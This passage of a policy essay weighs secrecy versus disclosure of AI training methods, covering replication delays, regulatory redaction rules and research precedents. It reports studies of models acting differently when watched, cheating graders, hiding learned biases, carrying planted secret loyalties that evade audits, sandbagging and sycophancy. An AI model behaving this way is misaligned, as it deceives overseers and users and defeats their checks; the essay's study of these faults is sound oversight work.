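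Epoch AI points out that even if a rival learned on release day exactly how a new closed model was made, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. A four-month gap between the two models would therefore include only about one month for working out the method.

On the other hand, a method may have been secret for some time before the model's release, and counting only from release leaves out that time. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4's training ended 218 days before OpenAI released it. They allow for a delay of up to 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

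Rivals can also narrow the gap without learning the method, by training on the closed model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the computation they need several-fold. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Training on outputs works less well for agents, which generally need large-scale RL and environments of their own. So a developer that withholds its papers but sells access to its model protects its agent training better than the model's reasoning.

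Together with the replications, the measured delay suggests that keeping a major method secret gains months rather than years, though the delay is a poor estimate of the time gained for any particular method.

### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer the standard analysis of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They start from the fact that it helps both, and look at what decides the balance:

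- whether attackers and defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, for example because they discovered it themselves
- whether each side has the skills and resources to use it
- how many more people would start working on a defence after publication
- whether an effective defence exists
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

Computer security has a long tradition of disclosing software flaws. This often works because attackers may already know about the flaw, and the software's owner can usually send a fix to millions of users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. If a model writes persuasive fake news, for instance, the weakness is in how people judge what they read, which a software update can't fix.

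Defenders can counter hacking agents by using the same agents to find and fix flaws first, but it is hard to get the fixes to users in time. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and an AI agent can now exploit that information faster than some vendors distribute the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

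Experts disagree about whether this favors attackers or defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two of them. Clem Delangue is the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agent. He says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

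Both were talking about finished models. A training method helps the hospital even less, since the hospital cannot train an agent, though a security company could use the method on its behalf. The balance therefore depends heavily on who the targets are. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and had a path for the attacker deliberately built in. A method that produces agents of this quality is a much greater threat to weakly protected organisations than to a bank with a security team.

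The premise is most plausible for methods that mainly improve attacks on targets that are slow to update, and least plausible for accounts of how agents cheat during training.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already tried to publish research without its methods. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

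In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board wanted scientists and health officials who needed the details to receive them privately. Nobody had a workable system for this, and a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication.

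On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation after reading revised versions of both papers. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions clarified that Fouchier's ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. Members also heard more about how knowledge of the mutations could help people who monitor the virus in birds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

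The episode is good evidence that withholding a method requires a way to give it to the people who need it. AI developers are better placed to do this, since METR and others already read their confidential material under agreements. The episode also shows how much a judgement of danger can change within four months when reviewers get better information about the same experiments.

Nobody is known to have misused the virus papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because a rare catastrophe might not happen for many years even if the risk were real. The comparison with AI is also loose, because repeating the virus experiments requires a specialised laboratory and hands-on skill, while using a complete RL recipe mainly requires computers and software engineers.

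### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It also withheld the training data and training code. Over the following months it released two larger versions, and on 5 November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights.

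Others made copies without waiting for OpenAI to release the original. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced one, but decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI and others. It later turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own full-size model. They had adapted published code from a similar project and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding did little good when people like them could reproduce the work so easily.

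OpenAI's delay therefore lasted just over six months and ended about eleven weeks before the company released the full model. That fits the pattern of later replications, but GPT-2 was easy to replicate because OpenAI had described the method openly and the model was cheap to train. A secret method for training agents, with costly environments, might take longer to replicate.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the danger was small, that the staged release gave people time to prepare, or that nobody was looking in the right places. The case is more useful for estimating how long a delay lasts than for judging whether the delay was worthwhile.

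### What a few months are worth

UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models get a few months to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The value of withholding a training method depends on how defenders use the delay. Suppose hospitals need eight months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and withholding a method would keep it from attackers for four months. If the hospitals start work now, withholding cuts the time they are exposed from eight months to four. If they start only when the attacks begin, withholding merely postpones the eight months of exposure. A four-month delay also helps little if the defence takes five years, as it might if hospitals had to replace their equipment.

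The hospitals can't begin until somebody warns them of the danger, so a developer that withholds the method and wants the delay to be useful has to publish a warning.

The broad version of the argument, which aims to slow down rival developers, needs a different use for the time gained. A leading developer could use it for safety work, or governments could use it to write rules. But the developer could also use it to get further ahead. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan worries that secrecy might even speed up the race, because better protection makes winning more valuable. If anyone could steal any model, Jordan suggests, companies would gain no profit or military advantage from training one and would invest much less.

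The evidence for this argument is thin. Rivals already catch up within months, yet the leading companies are still investing enormous sums. The same logic would also count against patents, which many economists think encourage useful invention. But Jordan's point does show that delaying one developer doesn't necessarily delay the whole field.

### What secrecy costs

Outside researchers lose the chance to check a developer's conclusions. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on evidence it had to remove. But it reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Evidence this ambiguous benefits most from being examined by more people, but almost nobody could see it.

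The same secrecy may extend to safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists reasons why a lab might hold back safety findings, one of which is that being "the only safe lab" can attract corporate customers. A commenter adds that much of this work concerns how to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to check. The same techniques make models more capable, so labs probably wouldn't want to publish them by default. If the techniques also prevent accidents, withholding them leaves rivals' models more dangerous as well as less capable.

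The usual reply is that developers can share sensitive findings privately. Another participant in the discussion suggests a trusted intermediary who would decide which details are safe to pass on. This would preserve much of the benefit for known organisations, but it would not help graduate students the intermediary had never heard of, as would have been the case with Gokaslan and Cohen.

Withholding also concentrates power. METR argues that very capable models could give labs immense power or radically change society, and that labs that develop them in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. If only a few companies know how to train the best agents, governments and the public rely on those companies to tell them what is possible.

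Defenders of withholding can answer that publication would not spread this power very far. Epoch AI thinks computing power matters most for competing at the frontier, and doubts that copying the leaders' methods could make up for having a tenth of their computing power. The leaders can also copy whatever others publish, so openness does not mainly help the weaker side. This is a good reason to doubt that open methods would let a university compete with OpenAI, but it addresses METR's concern less well, because citizens and legislators need to understand what a company is doing even if they do not want to compete with it.

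Finally, keeping methods secret from capable spies is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for methods. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The highest two, which would be needed against the most capable spies, could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer that only stops publishing spends less, but its methods can still be stolen.

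### When the argument goes through

The narrow argument, about misuse, works for a particular method under these conditions:

- Tests show that the method adds a large amount of a specific dangerous ability to the best open model available.
- Outsiders are unlikely to infer the method from the finished model, and the developer has no sign that another lab is about to publish it.
- Defenders have started to prepare, and a few more months would make a real difference to them.
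- The developer publishes the warning and withholds only the details needed to repeat the work.
- Regulators or outside evaluators can read the withheld details and confirm that the reason is safety.
- The developer sets a date to reconsider, since the advantage may last only a few months.

A set of environments that reliably taught open models to take over realistic company networks could meet all of these conditions. A better way of averaging rewards would fail the first. RL for reasoning is harder to classify. It added a great deal of general ability, but rivals could tell from the product what to look for, and several found it within months.

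Anthropic's broader version, which covers anything that could speed up another developer, needs one further condition, that the developer has good reason to think its rivals would be less careful with the method than it is. That may be true of some rivals, but a company has a commercial interest in believing it of all of them, so someone else should judge.

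## The argument for disclosing training methods

A developer that withholds its methods because it doubts its rivals' care is asking outsiders to trust its own. People who favour disclosure reply that outsiders can't judge that care without knowing how the developer trains its models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training shapes how a model behaves, including in ways the developer did not intend.
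2. Tests of the finished model cannot reveal all of those effects.
3. Outsiders who could see how a developer trained a model would notice problems that the developer missed or hid.
4. When people notice a problem, someone corrects it.

Even if all four claims are true, they support disclosure only to whoever can notice and correct problems, which might be a regulator or an evaluator rather than the public.

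### How rewards shape behaviour

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company unintentionally trained ChatGPT to talk about goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had rewarded the model for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't.

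The reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, yet mentions of goblins rose almost as fast, in relative terms, without that instruction. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it thinks that reusing a model's own answers as training examples reinforces such habits. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, so it picked up the habit too, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality.

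A more serious case came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked like improvements may have combined to cause this behavior. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

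Both accounts come from the company that had the training records, and they make the premise hard to dispute. It is less clear how much an outsider could have predicted. Someone who read a description of GPT-4o's training before the update, including the new reward and its approximate weight, might well have worried about flattery, since people tend to like agreement. But no description of a reward for nerdiness would have led anyone to expect goblins. To find those in advance, an outsider would have needed to obtain the grader and run it on pairs of answers.

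### What tests of the finished model miss

Suppose a developer trains a model on the 500 questions in a coding benchmark, and the model then scores 90% on it. A model that had learned to program might get the same score, and repeating the test wouldn't distinguish the two. An outsider could write new questions, but that takes work and a reason to be suspicious. If the developer discloses that it trained the model on the benchmark, outsiders know without further testing that the score isn't reliable evidence of programming ability.

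*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites Epoch AI's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as a sign that such tests need clearer norms. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of its problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to rely on the company's assurance that it had not.

A model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is watching. In one test, OpenAI told a model not to use code for its intermediate calculations. In its chain of thought, the model considered whether anyone would know if it used code, concluded that the code would be visible, and seemed to decide to obey. A tester who saw only the final answer would have concluded that the model follows instructions.

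Reading the model's reasoning helped there, but it doesn't always. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary experiment that used RL to teach a model with 7 billion weights simple biases in approving loans, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. Anyone who saw the reward would have spotted the bias at once. A bank could also have found the bias toward Canadians by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in nationality, but only if it had thought to test for nationality.

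Testers find a behaviour much harder to guess when someone has hidden it on purpose. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances one person's or group's interests while otherwise acting normally. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Testers who could only talk to the models, and did not know which politician to ask about, could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones, and knowing the politician helped only a little.

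Reviewing the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of it for suspicious content. Even when only about 3% of the data was planted, one of the three highest-rated conversations came from the planted set, which would be enough to start an investigation. But three conversations is a tiny sample, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise with models that hid some of their abilities. Testers who knew nothing about the training misjudged most of the five models.

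Tests miss some problems, and the amount of detail needed to expose them depends on whether the developer is honest. If a developer accidentally trained on a benchmark, it can reveal the problem by naming the benchmark in a description of its training. But a developer that deliberately trained a model to be secretly loyal to someone would leave this out, so outsiders could only hope to find it by examining the training data and records.

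### What outsiders add

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has accidentally given graders access to a model's chain of thought. It built an automated system to check for this and found that it had happened in some training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

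Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to the safety research group Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company and judges that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about releasing the affected models. But the reviewers also point out that, although OpenAI showed that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, a difference too small to measure could still matter if the model made enough attempts.

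The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time. That would affect

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. In a training run of one million attempts, the model would get 15 such lessons, which may be too few to change anything. In a run of one billion it would get 15,000, and it could well learn to stop mentioning power without losing the desire for it. Redwood Research thought an outcome like this unlikely but could not exclude it, partly because OpenAI left out the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive.

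The review is good evidence that outsiders can improve a developer's account, because OpenAI added answers to the reviewers' most important questions before the review came out. The amount of RL was still missing. Even a rough figure would have helped, and it would have been far from enough to let someone reproduce the training.

It is weaker evidence that outsiders would find problems in the first place. OpenAI itself found both this fault and the source of the goblins. Users noticed the goblins and the flattery by using the product, without needing any disclosure. In these cases, outsiders helped spot odd behaviour and judge how serious a fault was, while people inside the company traced the cause. That may only be because the insiders had the records, and nobody can say how many faults outsiders would have found if they had seen them too.

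Even a careful reader of a good description would miss some faults. OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* describes a coding agent that discovered two ways to cheat in nearly all of its training environments. A statement that tests scored the agent's work would have been true but revealed neither. Someone had to read the grader's code or watch the agent at work to find them.

This table separates what a reader needs to understand a claim about training from what an outsider needs to check it:

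| Developer's claim | To understand it | To check it |
|---|---|---|
| We did not train on this benchmark | Naming | A search of the training data |
| No grader saw the model's reasoning | Naming | Grader settings and training logs |
| A fault affected too little training to matter | Description, including the number of attempts | Training logs, or a second run without the fault |
| The reward penalised actions the user had not authorised | Description | The grader's code or checklist, and a sample of scored attempts |

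The material in the last column comes close to a recipe, and publishing it could be as dangerous as publishing one. That risk justifies limiting disclosure to regulators or evaluators, but it doesn't justify withholding the material from everyone.

### Total research transparency

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) argues for the most ambitious proposal, which would give everyone nearly all of that material. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues from experience, having just helped run the assessment of four AI companies behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance and then write questions that were obviously relevant to that argument. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but it could not ask the company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and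 communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them.

A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking questions like "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Such questions can only uncover problems that the evaluator has thought of and the company knows about.

Under total research transparency, anyone could see almost everything that a researcher at an AI company can see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Outsiders would not have to justify each request, and they could discuss their findings with anyone. If a company broke the spirit of a rule, researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to point it out. Cotra adds that the public has an interest in how companies train systems that governments and armies may come to depend on,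 and that openness would make secret loyalties much harder to plant.

The idea comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The plan relies on transparency so that each side can see that the other is keeping to the agreement.

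The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that companies do their research in special data centres that record all of it. Anyone who asked could see the code, prompts and models' chains of thought. The weights, some training data and some settings would go into a closed database that no human could view directly. To make the weights hard to steal, the data centres would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left.

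At that rate a model of one terabyte would take more than 11 days to get out, even if it used the whole connection. A training script of 100 kilobytes would take a tenth of a second. The limit protects weights but does almost nothing to protect methods, and the plan accepts this. It compares four arrangements and gives a rough guess at how much of the progress in methods would leak under three of them:

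| Arrangement | What the public learns about research | Share of progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything, immediately | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports by auditors, with redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers may not leave the site | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | There is no such research to learn about | Not applicable |

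The plan stresses that its estimates are guesses by people who are not security experts. If those guesses are roughly right, redacting reports to hide training methods gains surprisingly little. Nearly half of the progress leaks anyway, because researchers who go home at night take much of what they know with them, and full publication adds only about 20 percentage points. The plan prefers to accept the leak because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than secret AI projects. It expects regulation to be better if academics and rival companies can examine the evidence, since officials would otherwise have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate.

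They also argue that openness would weaken the incentive to race. A company might develop models that reason in a form humans can't read, despite the danger, because it fears a rival will do so first. If everyone could see everyone else's methods at once, the company would gain no lasting advantage from taking the risk and would know that no rival had secretly started.

Disclosure only works if all the leading developers open up together, because a company that published everything on its own would hand its methods to rivals that were still racing. Plan A also relies on governments to limit how fast companies develop new methods, which is its main answer to leaks. It therefore gives little support to a law that makes one country's developers publish everything while developers elsewhere publish nothing.

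The plan probably also overstates how well total transparency would protect against secret loyalties. Its reasoning is that every step of training would leave a public trail, which would more or less end the threat. But some of the training data would stay in the closed database, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment the evidence was in the training data. Someone who wanted to plant a loyalty would try to put the examples in that database, where nobody could read them.

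Cotra concedes that total transparency would have enormous downsides. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. The United States would lose a large part of its lead over China, though it would keep the large part that comes from its greater computing power. Cotra expects the world to settle for more limited disclosure, based on audits by outside organisations, and thinks that could still achieve a lot. But Cotra thinks anything less than total transparency makes it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems.

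### Open evidence in an unsettled science

Two months later, Cotra (2026) made a more modest case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Several incidents of misbehaving AI agents had led people to call for outside auditors to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thought this premature because the claims were too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. As with other benchmarks, but with higher stakes, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

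Cotra argues that the field first needs much more evidence, and that whoever produces it should publish as much as possible. One reason is that companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry join the debate about safety standards. They stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

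The argument about unsettled science is persuasive, and it applies more widely than an argument from distrust, because even a completely honest company doesn't yet know which facts about its training will matter. A regulator in a mature field can ask for the few numbers that predict an accident, but a short form with fixed questions about AI training will probably leave out something important.

Cotra's proposal covers evidence about risk, such as how a company trains a model to behave well, how it monitors the model and whether either works, rather than everything the company knows about building agents. METR had given its own views on what outsiders need to see in a June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* But to learn from such evidence, other companies need enough detail to repeat the work on their own systems. Most monitoring methods are safe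 to share in that detail, but some methods for supervising models also make the models more capable.

Cotra also answers the complaint that nobody reads these documents. Researchers at AI companies tell Cotra that they read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems, but usually find too little detail. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman calls most of the companies' safety frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing". If so, the main problem is that the documents contain too little useful information, not that too few people read them. The readers who matter may number only a few hundred, but Redwood Research's review shows that even a few of them can do a lot.

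### When disclosure discourages looking

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* admits that total transparency could encourage "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests for misbehaviour and other research that might make them look bad, because they would have to publish the results.

OpenAI voluntarily built a system to detect graders that had seen the model's reasoning, ran it on past training and published the embarrassing results. Redwood Research had already criticised Anthropic's checks over a similar fault, although it welcomed Anthropic's openness about the fault. A third developer seeing this might decide it was more prudent never to build such a system, and could then truthfully report that it knew of no faults.

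A disclosure rule can reduce this temptation if it requires developers to report which checks they ran as well as what they found. A developer that has to say whether it looked for graders that saw the reasoning can't present a failure to look as a clean result. Developers would only have to name their checks, so the rule would reveal very little about methods. A company could still run a weak check, which is one reason to let evaluators run their own.

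Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can disclose only what they know, and that developers alone do not fully understand the risks of their models. Their report therefore recommends legal protection for outside researchers who test models for risks. Many companies' terms of service forbid this testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

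### Whether notice leads to correction

The best evidence for the last premise is OpenAI's handling of the flattering GPT-4o. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. But users had seen the problem for themselves and could complain or leave. Although OpenAI undid the update, a critic noted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that it never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Readers couldn't tell whether it had corrected the cause of the flattery.

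Developers face much less pressure over training faults that users can't see. Other industries offer some evidence of what happens in such cases. A report by Bommasani and colleagues, requested by California's governor and published in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53, draws heavily on the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health."

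In the terms used for AI training, the 1960s cigarette warning named the danger without describing it. Bommasani and colleagues think a stronger warning would have changed smokers' behaviour more. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can test how smokers at the time would have responded to a different label. They conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. They want governments to "trust but verify" by requiring companies to disclose and having someone independent check the disclosures.

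Economists have tried to measure the effect of mandatory disclosure more directly. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for food poisoning there with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. It found that the grades had reduced admissions by 20%, and the result became a standard argument for disclosure laws.

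*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the earlier finding did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so hospital admissions there would have fallen anyway. The same method showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

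Disclosure should work well for restaurant grades, because customers see a single letter at the door and can eat somewhere else. If it is hard to show a benefit even there, it isn't safe to assume that publishing a technical description of RL will by itself change a company's conduct. The comparison is imperfect, because the readers of such a description are mostly experts and regulators, who can do more with it than a diner can with a letter grade, provided they have some power over the company.

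Bommasani and colleagues want much of the information to be public because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. They think some of it may be better given to a government agency or a certified auditor. They name five areas where the industry most needs to be more transparent: how companies acquire data, how they manage risks, how they secure their models, how they test models before release, and what happens to models after release. RL methods are not a separate area, but a full account of how a company manages risks would have to mention them.

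Disclosure by itself also does nothing for people already harmed. Cigarette packs had carried warnings for more than three decades before lawsuits led the large tobacco companies to settle with the states in 1998. The payments over the first 25 years came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion. Likewise, if an agent deletes a firm's records because of a badly designed reward, the firm might read about the reward in a system card, but it still has to sue or complain to a regulator.

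A detailed record of training would help that firm in court, so a company's lawyers might want to keep the record short. Bommasani and colleagues expect careful companies to have the opposite incentive, since they could use published and independently verified safety practices to defend themselves. Both effects are likely, because a company confident in its training would gain from a detailed record, while one with something to hide would write as little as the law allowed. A rule that lets developers choose the level of detail will therefore get the least information from the companies that most need watching.

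## Trade secrets, safety redactions and constitutional limits

Developers choose how much to write about training and, in most cases, what to redact before publication. They may redact a passage because it is a trade secret or because publishing it would be dangerous, and readers usually can't tell which from the redaction alone.

### Two grounds for the same cut

California and federal law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. California's definition expressly includes methods, techniques and processes, so it easily covers a way of training an agent. The owner doesn't have to show that disclosure would hurt anyone else.

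A safety ground protects third parties, such as a hospital whose network an agent might attack, and can cover information that is worth nothing to the developer. A prompt that reliably gets around a model's refusals has little commercial value, but there is a good safety reason not to publish it. He and colleagues tested a reward-averaging method that a company could profit from keeping secret, but publishing it would not particularly endanger anyone.

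The owner of a trade secret can sell it to anyone, since only the owner stands to lose. But a developer that withholds a method to protect hospitals defeats that purpose if it sells the method to any buyer. Trade secret law also lets rivals discover a method independently or work it out from the product, and if a rival is careless, its discovery endangers hospitals as much as a leak would.

A developer can truthfully claim both trade secrecy and safety as grounds for withholding the same paragraph. For example, environments that taught agents to take over realistic company networks would be expensive to build, valuable to competitors and useful to criminals. The developer's reason still matters because it affects who should see the paragraph. A developer protecting a trade secret should be willing to show the paragraph to a regulator that keeps secrets, but not to a competitor. If the concern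 is danger, the developer may want to warn competitors and may worry about every extra copy, including the regulator's.

### OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-4's methods

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, omitted the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but didn't say which omissions each reason applied to.

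Safety is a better reason for withholding some items than others. A detailed training method could have helped a careless developer build a similar model. The type of hardware would have helped much less, although rivals might have learned from the amount of computation how much they needed to spend. Details of the dataset could also have exposed OpenAI to copyright claims, a possible motive that the report doesn't mention.

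Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became more powerful. His statement suggests that OpenAI would have withheld most of the list in 2023 even if it had seen no danger in publishing.

OpenAI wrote in its report that it planned to show further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A company worried only about rivals would have less reason to ask for that advice. But OpenAI didn't name the advisers or specify what they would see, so readers couldn't check whether safety alone would have justified any of the cuts.

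### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers remove

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years.

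Suppose a developer cuts two paragraphs about training from its summary of catastrophic risks. It could explain the cut like this:

> We removed two paragraphs describing the simulated company networks where the model practised, because the details would help others train agents to attack real networks. We have shown the paragraphs to a government evaluator.

A developer could also write, "We removed confidential information to protect trade secrets and public safety." That is much less useful than a specific note, but the clause doesn't clearly rule it out. The clause doesn't require a separate ground for each cut or appoint anyone to check that the ground is genuine. The five-year rule matters mainly because the Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation.

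SB 53 also requires developers to justify only their redactions. It doesn't require them to describe training, so a developer that never does has nothing to redact or justify. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving training out.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's redaction clause. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter because it let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, public safety, privacy and legally confidential information, but they had to keep the full text for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

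That arrangement addressed both grounds fairly well. The public copy protected the company's advantage and withheld dangerous details, while officials could check whether a redaction was justified. The replacement clause offers the public an explanation but gives officials no similar right to see what the developer removed.

### Signs of which ground is at work

Outsiders can't read a developer's mind, but they can look at how it treats the information:

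| What outsiders can look for | Suggests a safety reason | Suggests a commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who else may read the passage | A competitor's safety staff, under an agreement | Nobody at any competitor |
| What the developer publishes in its place | A warning and a way to test for the danger | Nothing |
| Which details it removes | Those tied to a specific dangerous ability | Costs, chip counts and general ways to save computation as well |
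| Who can buy the material | Only customers the seller has checked | Anyone who pays |
| What happens once defenders are ready | The developer reconsiders | The passage stays secret |

Sharing a withheld training method with a competitor's safety staff is the strongest evidence that a company is concerned about safety, because a company mainly protecting its lead would have reason not to share. Refusing to share is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Cotra noted that private exchanges between competitors are legally awkward, so a company with a sincere safety concern might still refuse on its lawyers' advice.

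Showing a regulator a passage withheld from the public is only limited evidence that the developer withheld it for safety. A company protecting a trade secret could do the same, provided the regulator must keep the passage confidential, as Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires. Refusing to show it to the regulator reveals more, because neither safety nor trade secrecy easily justifies the refusal, unless the developer has specific doubts about the regulator's security and also won't let officials read the passage on its own premises.

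The November 2026 cuts to METR's assessment of Anthropic show how the signs of a redaction's purpose can conflict. METR's staff had read the material, so Anthropic was willing to let outsiders check it. But Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could speed up other developers, is consistent with protecting either trade secrets or safety. Readers would have learned much more from a note on each cut stating which ground applied.

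### xAI's case against AB 2013

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no redaction clause. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop him enforcing it. The company, which develops the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The day after suing, it posted a short disclosure that it believed revealed no trade secrets.

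In January, xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. The motion, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), makes three constitutional claims.

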